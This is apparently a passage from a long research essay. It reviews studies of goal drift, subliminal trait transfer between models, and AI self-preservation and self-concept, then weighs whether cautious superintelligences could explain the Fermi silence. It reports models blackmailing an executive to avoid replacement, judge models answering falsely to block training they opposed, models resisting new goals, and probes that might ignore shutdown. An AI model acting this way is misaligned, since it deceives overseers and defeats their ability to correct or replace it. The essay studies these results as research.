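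Another version of the test is closer to the situation of a probe whose goal is to make paperclips. The probe may have to spend centuries building factories and more probes first, and it must do so without coming to value them for their own sake. Arike and colleagues told the models to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions once the fund had met a target. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the worse the models were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. The models were generally worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones.

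Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with 64 rounds before the switch. That is impressive for a 2024 model, but a parent AI would need far more evidence. By the 3/*n* rule for independent tests, 240 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1.25 percent.

The results suggest that models drift because they tend to continue whatever pattern they see in their past behavior, not because they forget, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single word, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of replies.

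### Drift that a later model inherits

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with several newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 rounds. This supports the view that better engineering can reduce drift, at least in a task this simple.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 rounds in which it had drifted, with its actions included in their own history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their goal when working alone, continued to drift. Models that reason at length before they act did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a second simulation, where models ranked hospital patients, nearly all recovered, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

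This is a warning for a parent AI that plans to restart a stored original whenever later copies seem to have changed. Even if its weights are intact, an original that takes over a drifted copy's records and work may continue the drift. The experiment tested an especially risky kind of handover, because the models had no sign that the earlier actions were someone else's. An original that knew the records were another AI's might judge them more critically.

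Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model would accept a new goal after acting on an old one. Each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its opening instructions to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although a version of Claude that reasoned first usually did. A parent AI could have the same trouble with a correction that arrives after centuries of work. However, the researchers changed the instructions without telling the models, and an announced correction might have worked better.

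### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A parent AI that wants a successor with a different design, but can't read its own goals, may have to train the successor on its own output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this kind of training can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, train a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student what its favorite animal is. The student sometimes says it loves cats too.

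Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the starting weights that teacher and student share. Suppose training gave the teacher a preference for cats by slightly changing its weights. Those changes also affect which numbers it writes. When a student that started with the same weights is trained to write similar numbers, its own weights move in a similar direction, and it acquires some of the preference. The same numbers need not have that effect on a model that started with different weights, and Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between such models.

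Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student models must have in common. They used mostly small models from the Pythia family and compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student came to favor the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

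| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Neither family nor architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

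Transfer occurred in every condition, so it doesn't require a shared start, but it was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same fully trained model. Sharing only the starting weights helped less, and in a second model family, OLMo, it didn't help at all. The median rise in OLMo was 9.6 points when teacher and student came from the same model and between 2 and 3.5 points for every other pairing.

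Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences, and two student models were trained on them. The student based on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the student based on Llama did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Skills follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers made a student based on the same model better at counting letters, but a student based on a different model scored 9.5 percent, practically the same as its control.

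This means that a successor built from a parent AI's weights would probably inherit more of the parent's unstated goals than one with a new design. But a probe's small control system can't have the same weights as a mind the size of a city, so it would probably inherit fewer of those goals.

A parent could improve its chances by giving the successor more information. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In tests on small models, teachers built from the same model as the student had no consistent advantage over other teachers. This is encouraging for a parent that wants to change designs, but the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When the researchers removed the names in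 a related version of the test, transfer fell sharply, and almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. The method may work mainly by showing the student the preference openly.

Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with its usual opening instructions, which identify it as Qwen. When tested with the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves, its teacher's favorite animal, in up to 50 percent of its answers, compared with about 13 percent when tested without instructions. The effect vanished when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues observed it when training all of a Pythia model's weights. A successor could therefore appear to have inherited a trait in one setting but not in another.

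Some experiments involve more serious traits than a fondness for wolves. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that students acquired their teachers' views on contested social questions from answers to tasks that included no opinion questions. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that an agent's preference for an unsafe action passed to its student even though the researchers had kept only records of safe behavior. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that traits can also pass through the scores a model gives as a judge during training, but not reliably.

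*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favorite colors and found that a student could come to prefer a color similar to its teacher's favorite over the favorite itself. A successor might likewise inherit a goal similar but not identical to its parent's. If the parent's training data looked harmless, inspecting it wouldn't reveal that the successor would inherit the parent's goal or an altered version of it.

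### Replacement by a system with the same goal

To distinguish self-preservation from goal-content integrity, researchers can tell a model that its replacement will have exactly the same goal. An AI that only wanted its goal achieved would have little reason to object, but one that wanted to keep running might still resist.

In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic placed leading models in fictional companies where someone planned to shut them down or replace them. Some models blackmailed an executive to prevent it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that this happened even when the replacement shared the model's goals. That looks like self-preservation, or at least something that goal-content integrity can't explain if the model believed what it was told. A conflict of goals could still make blackmail more common.

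Anthropic had also limited the models' choices in these scenarios to force them to act in certain ways, as the company emphasized (Fortune, 2025). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since greatly reduced misbehavior in the original blackmail tests. Developers can therefore train a model to behave better in situations they know about, but that improvement is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in situations they haven't tested.

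A model's willingness to do harm also depends on the goal it would otherwise have to abandon. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, choose between abandoning a goal and harming someone to keep it. They ranked the goals by importance and the harms by severity, both as judged by the model. It chose harm more readily when the goal was more important. Adding the effects of goal importance and harm severity explained more than half the variation in its choices, even for combinations held out when estimating those effects.

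In a simulated office, where it had to find the relevant facts in a mailbox, the same model rarely did anything harmful, mostly because it never reached a decision rather than because it refused. Low rates of harm in weak models therefore give a parent AI little evidence that its successors would be safe, since they would be much better at working out what to do.

### What a model counts as itself

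Whether a copy of an AI is its competitor depends partly on what the AI considers itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of each of five open-weight models to identify with its weights, its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that explained what it was and when it would end, without expressing any wishes or judgments.

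In one scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to another system. In another, the model had developed a more capable successor and had to choose whether the successor would be a continuation of the model, subordinate to the model or obedient to the human operator. The table gives the average rates.

| What the model identifies with | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Makes its successor a continuation of itself |
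|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% | 10% |

Models that identified with their goal behaved much like an AI with an impersonal goal and nearly always gave way to an identical system. Models that identified with their running process usually refused to give way even to a perfect copy, as an AI with a self-referential goal might. The original models fit neither pattern. They were slightly more willing to give way to an unrelated system than to an identical one. They regarded an identical system as themselves in fewer than 1 percent of answers, so running as many copies evidently hadn't led them to identify with all the copies.

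A parent AI might reduce conflict by training its probes to identify with their shared goal, but this could also make the probes harder to control when they build successors. The original models made the successor obey the operator 96 percent of the time, while models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time. In 42 to 45 percent of answers, these models also approved a copy of themselves that served no practical purpose, compared with 15 percent for the original models. A probe's tendency to continue itself helps to preserve whatever goal it has, even if that goal has drifted from the parent's.

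The models gave multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, and none of them could copy itself or train anything. Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The results show that a small amount of training can change a model's answers about which replacements it would accept, but not that the model would act on those answers.

### Protecting values in later models

In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, models went further and interfered with training. The researchers asked several Claude models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In each case the other AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct answer was no. When the judges learned that developers would use this answer to discourage such refusals in future models, they often answered yes. Some reasoned openly that the truthful answer would train away behavior they considered right. The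 judges gave the wrong answer much less often when the researchers reversed the consequences.

This resembles goal-content integrity across generations, because the judges were protecting values in models that did not exist yet. Some judges thought they were protecting their own future versions, while others objected to training any AI to obey harmful requests. The researchers chose these cases because Claude models care about them, so the rates are weak evidence of how other models would act on their own values. Clearer definitions and the option to decline greatly reduced the false answers but did not eliminate them.

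It could be dangerous for a parent AI to rely on earlier successors to inspect later ones. Inspectors that care about what the next generation will value may report what serves their own goals. This would help the parent while the inspectors remained loyal, but if their goals had changed, their reports could hide the fault that the parent most needed to find.

### Building a successor

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports that recent models' best attempt at inventing a training method achieved only 15 percent of the gain from a human-designed method they had never seen. Recent models do better at carrying out known procedures. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself from fairly vague instructions.

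AI progress is also speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an assessment by the independent evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 30, 2026) notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

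Salib predicted that AIs would recognize the risk from successors before they could improve themselves unaided, and these results fit that prediction. The judges that gave false answers already understood that training could change what later models value. Salib also predicted that reliable alignment would come last, but that remains open because present models are not yet designing their successors alone.

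## What the silent sky says about whether machines hold back

If other civilizations built superintelligences long ago, we might see evidence of what those machines did. Astronomers have found none. The machines may have held back from expanding because they feared their successors, but several other things could also explain the lack of evidence, including that no such machines existed.

### Why a hostile AI would be visible

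*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 LessWrong post by Gregory Lewis, explains why misaligned, or "unfriendly", AI (UFAI) is a poor candidate for the Great Filter. A civilization destroyed by its own AI would never colonize anything, but the filter has to stop anything from spreading through space, including machines. An AI that destroyed its makers would presumably still expand to get the resources of other stars. Nobody has seen such an AI, and none has wiped out humanity, so this kind of disaster can't be the main part of the filter.

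Hanson had made the same point in *Beware future filters* (2010), where he credited it to the researcher Katja Grace. If unfriendly AI were common, he wrote, "we'd see the paperclips out there". He also ruled out a change in the values of humanity's descendants as an explanation for the silence, because descendants with strange values would be just as visible. Probes whose goals have drifted would be visible too, so drift can explain the silence only if fear of it prevents their launch.

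The objection shows only that the silence is no evidence that AI is dangerous. Humans could still lose control of their own AI, even if they are alone because the main filter is an early step, such as the origin of life.

Grace also argued that humans should expect more of the Great Filter to lie ahead than they otherwise would. One reason is that a late filter lets many civilizations reach humanity's present stage, which makes it less surprising that observers like us exist. Universal restraint among superintelligences would be a late filter, so this argument would support it, but would not support a hostile AI that expanded. The support is weak, though, because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

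Fear of successors is one answer to the visibility objection. An AI might destroy its makers and then stay at home because it couldn't trust its probes. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson considers a similar possible filter, a government ban on colonies, but he thinks it's not very likely and finds it hard to imagine such a ban lasting as long as the civilization.

Most other disasters have a different weakness as filters, in that their effects might not last. Earth can probably support life for another 1.5 billion years, so another technological species might evolve after a war or pandemic that left some animals alive. A superintelligence that stayed on Earth could prevent that species from launching anything too, so it would be a more thorough filter than a war, provided it remained cautious.

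### Looking for builders that stayed at home

Fear of distant successors gives an AI no reason to hold back around its own star. Messages there take hours at most, so it can inspect and correct its machines. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would probably try to use all of its star's light.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers could look for the heat from energy collectors around a star. The collectors absorb the star's light and must eventually give off the same amount of energy as heat, so a swarm of them, called a Dyson sphere, would dim the star and glow in the infrared. Ellery gives a likely temperature of 200 to 400 kelvin, at which the glow is strongest at wavelengths of roughly 10 to 20 micrometers.

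If superintelligences usually expand, some galaxies should glow in the infrared because machines surround most of their stars. If they usually stay at home, there should instead be isolated Dyson spheres among untouched stars, though an AI with modest needs might produce neither sign.

The largest search for transformed galaxies, G-HAT, used data from NASA's WISE infrared satellite to examine about 100,000 galaxies. It found none in which more than 85 percent of the starlight had become waste heat. By the 3/*n* rule, such galaxies probably make up fewer than 1 in 33,000 of the kind surveyed. Machines that captured half of a galaxy's light would be harder to rule out, because dust can have the same effect. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, adds that the result does not rule out machines that spread while using little energy.

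Builders might also put their collectors somewhere colder. *Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies* (Osmanov, 2025) considers structures so far from a galaxy's center that their radiation would blend into the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the early universe. WISE would miss these. But collectors that far out would need a much larger area to collect the same amount of light, so an AI that mainly wanted energy would have little reason to put them there.

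### The candidates of Project Hephaistos

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) set upper limits on how common partial spheres are out to about 16,000 light-years. Dust around young stars glows in the infrared, as Dyson spheres would, so the limits are weak except for spheres that cover nearly all of their star.

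Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars and picked out seven candidates whose extra infrared light matched spheres capturing between 7 and 17 percent of the star's output. All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, and lie within about 1,000 light-years. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined these seven and three similar stars more closely. The stars looked like ordinary M dwarfs, and those with spectra showed no sign of being young, as stars with so much dust usually are. They found no clear explanation for the infrared light.

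Using the James Webb Space Telescope, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (*Project Hephaistos*, 2026) have explained two of the seven candidates. They found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. WISE blurs infrared light over 6 arcseconds or more, so it had recorded each star and its neighboring galaxy as one object. The stars supply about 80 percent of the combined light at 5.6 micrometers, but at 15 micrometers only about 2 percent in one case and 10 percent in the other. A Dyson sphere with the inferred temperature would be so close to its star that even Webb would show a single point. The spectra confirm that the extra light comes from far outside the Milky Way. One galaxy probably contains a black hole surrounded by hot dust, and the other is forming stars rapidly.

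The remaining five may well have similar explanations. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each source's apparent position shifts between visible and infrared light, as it should if a second object lies behind the star. Zackrisson and colleagues report that most of the candidates show such a shift. Several also have a radio source nearby, including candidate G, whose nearby source is the subject of *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025). Only about 0.5 percent of M dwarfs give off detectable steady radio waves, so a galaxy behind the star is more likely. A search of five million stars for unusual infrared light will turn up a few of these rare alignments.

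Even if every candidate is a false alarm, the search is weak evidence about whether machines hold back. It covered only one in 20,000 of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars. If that sample is typical and the search would have caught any Dyson sphere in it, we can be 95 percent confident that the Galaxy has fewer than about 60,000 of them. If the Galaxy had 1,000, the sample would have had only a 5 percent chance of including even one. The search would also have missed any sphere that hid its star completely, because it used a catalogue of visible stars.

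### How little of the Solar System anyone has searched

We also see no alien machines near Earth. Hanson expected an expanding civilization to use nearly all the matter and energy it could reach, even in "backwater" solar systems like ours. The asteroids and moons are still here, which is good evidence against an old expansion of that kind but much weaker evidence against a few probes that stopped to copy themselves.

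Ellery calls exploration of the Solar System "cursory" and argues that the search for alien technology has neglected it. Erosion and moving continents would have erased most old traces on Earth, so the Moon and asteroids are better places to look. But evidence of mining might be hard to recognize even there. A self-replicating probe would benefit from wasting little and reusing old machinery. The clays its chemical processing would leave behind resemble minerals that form naturally on asteroids. Many asteroids are already loose piles of rubble, so marks from digging might not stand out.

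He considers the Moon more promising because its gravity would make factory work easier. If a probe built nuclear reactors there, they might have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Another possibility is a machine buried on purpose for a species advanced enough to find it. Until someone looks for such traces, our not having found small artifacts is weak evidence that none exist.

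### How nearly universal restraint would have to be

Suppose that *N* superintelligences arose early enough for their expansion to be visible by now, and that each independently holds back with probability *q*. The chance that all of them hold back is *q*ᴺ. If there were 1,000 and each had a 99 percent chance of holding back, the chance that we would see no expansion would be about 0.00004.

| Chance that each AI holds back | Silence with 10 AIs | Silence with 1,000 AIs | Silence with 1 million AIs |
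|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |

A superintelligence also has to keep holding back. Suppose each of the 1,000 had only a one-in-a-million chance of launching in any million years. Over five billion years, we would expect about five of them to launch, and the chance that none did would be about 0.7 percent.

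Restraint could be this widespread if the AIs shared a reason for it. For example, if no mind could align its successors, the AIs' decisions would no longer be independent. A 10 percent chance that such a reason exists and would stop every AI from expanding would give at least a 10 percent chance of silence, whether there were 1,000 AIs or a million.

Impossible alignment would explain the silence only if every AI also realized that alignment was impossible. An AI that wrongly believed it had solved the problem would launch probes, and disloyal probes would be as visible as loyal ones. If 1 percent of the 1,000 AIs made this mistake independently, the chance of silence would again be 0.00004. A very hard problem whose failures are easy to miss would produce this kind of mistake.

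An AI might launch probes even if it knew it couldn't align its successors. In the earlier decision model, an AI with linear value and ten billion stars to gain should launch if the chance of loyalty is above about one in ten billion. The impossibility of alignment would therefore prevent a launch only if probes practically never stayed loyal even by luck, which is a much stronger claim than that no method can guarantee loyalty. Even if aligning minds were impossible, the AI could still send machines too simple to have goals of their own.

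The AIs most likely to hold back are those with bounded value and those that think a rival would make the stars worse than if they were left empty. But an AI's values depend on its makers and on accidents of its training. Unless something pushes nearly all superintelligences toward cautious values, some would still be willing to launch even if they all faced the same obstacle.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed another common cause in 2026. He argued that civilizations will hand their biggest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop galactic expansion if the motive was mainly prestige or romance. Ivliev similarly replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that wants to preserve knowledge or protect itself from disaster has a reason to send probes other than prestige or romance.

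### Other explanations for the silence

There may have been no earlier superintelligences. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that the paradox comes largely from treating guesses as known values. Suppose there is an even chance that a typical galaxy has 200 civilizations, and that otherwise almost no galaxy has any. The expected number is about 100 per galaxy, but any given galaxy is still about as likely as not to be empty. Scientists' uncertainty about the origin of life spans many powers of ten, so the real case is more extreme. After taking the silence into account, the paper puts the chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 percent, and in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 percent.

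Expansion might also be under way but too fast for anyone to see it coming. If machines spread from one point at a fraction *v* of light speed, then at any later time they fill *v*³ of the volume that light from their first launch has reached. Only observers in the remaining 1 − *v*³ could see them from outside. This remaining share is 87.5 percent of the volume at half light speed, but only 3 percent at 99 percent of light speed. If the machines prevent new civilizations from arising wherever they settle, observers who evolve later will do so only in untouched space.

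This selection effect is central to Hanson and colleagues' model of fast expanders, often called "grabby aliens". Expanders must also be rare enough that none has yet reached Earth. Speed alone can't explain why nobody has taken the Solar System, because a builder that started a billion years ago anywhere in the Galaxy would have arrived long before humans. Under this explanation, as long as a few superintelligences are not cautious, most of them could be.

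Ivliev suggests that machines might expand quietly. His paper, which presents no new observations, considers civilizations that can put AI in charge of self-extending industry away from their home planet. Such a civilization could send 10-kilogram probes at 1 percent of light speed. Each would have about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth's orbit would receive in about nine hours. One launch a year would reach some 10,000 nearby stars over 10,000 years. If each successful probe made only two or three more, their number could reach between a million and a billion within a few million years, without changing how any star looks from Earth.

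He replies to Sagan and Newman's fear of runaway probes that only uncontrolled replication is so dangerous. A careful AI could limit the number of copies, audit them, build them partly with spare parts from home, or send probes that don't replicate at all. These measures reduce the danger, but the plan assumes the sender "retains termination authority on each node", and a probe whose goals have changed may ignore an order to shut down. The plan therefore still depends on successor alignment, although limits on copying make a failure less harmful. A lineage of probes that escaped the limits would also no longer be quiet.

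Ivliev's cost comparison leaves out this risk. He argues that sending backups is rational when

*pV* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilization without backups, *V* is the value of its survival, and *c* is the cost of the program. Suppose that launching also adds a chance *r*, over the same period, that the probes themselves destroy the sender. The condition becomes

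*pV* > *c* + *rV*.

Since *c* is tiny, this means roughly that *p* must be greater than *r*, so an AI should send backups only if they protect it from more danger than they create. Probes that can't replicate might easily pass this test, but capable minds that can copy themselves might not.

Quiet expansion could explain why the sky looks empty, but Ivliev doesn't rely on it alone. He expects that an old expansion would have left probes in or near the Solar System, and concludes that most likely no expanding civilization arose close enough to reach us. That conclusion is premature because people have searched so little of the Solar System.

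### Restraint or absence

The silence is strong evidence against the combined claim that many superintelligences arose long ago and each decided independently whether to expand visibly. It is much less useful for determining whether earlier superintelligences all held back or never existed. The following starting probabilities are only illustrative and leave out quiet and very fast expansion.

| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Chance of silence | Probability after seeing silence |
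|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier superintelligence arose within range | 50% | 100% | 91% |
| 1,000 arose, and all had a common reason to hold back | 5% | 100% | 9% |
| 1,000 arose, and each held back independently with a 99% chance | 45% | 0.004% | Less than 0.01% |

The probability of universal restraint nearly doubles, but absence is still ten times as likely as restraint. Silence is certain under both hypotheses, so further silence could not change that ratio. Including quiet and very fast expansion as hypotheses would leave restraint with a smaller share of the probability.

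If biologists found that life had started independently on several planets, an early filter would become a less likely explanation for an empty Galaxy, and later filters, including restraint, would become more likely. A confirmed Dyson sphere among untouched stars would be more direct evidence of restraint. Filling the Galaxy takes only a small fraction of its age, so astronomers would be unlikely to catch a builder just before it spread. Several isolated spheres would suggest that capable builders often stay at home, though they wouldn't show whether fear of successors was the reason.
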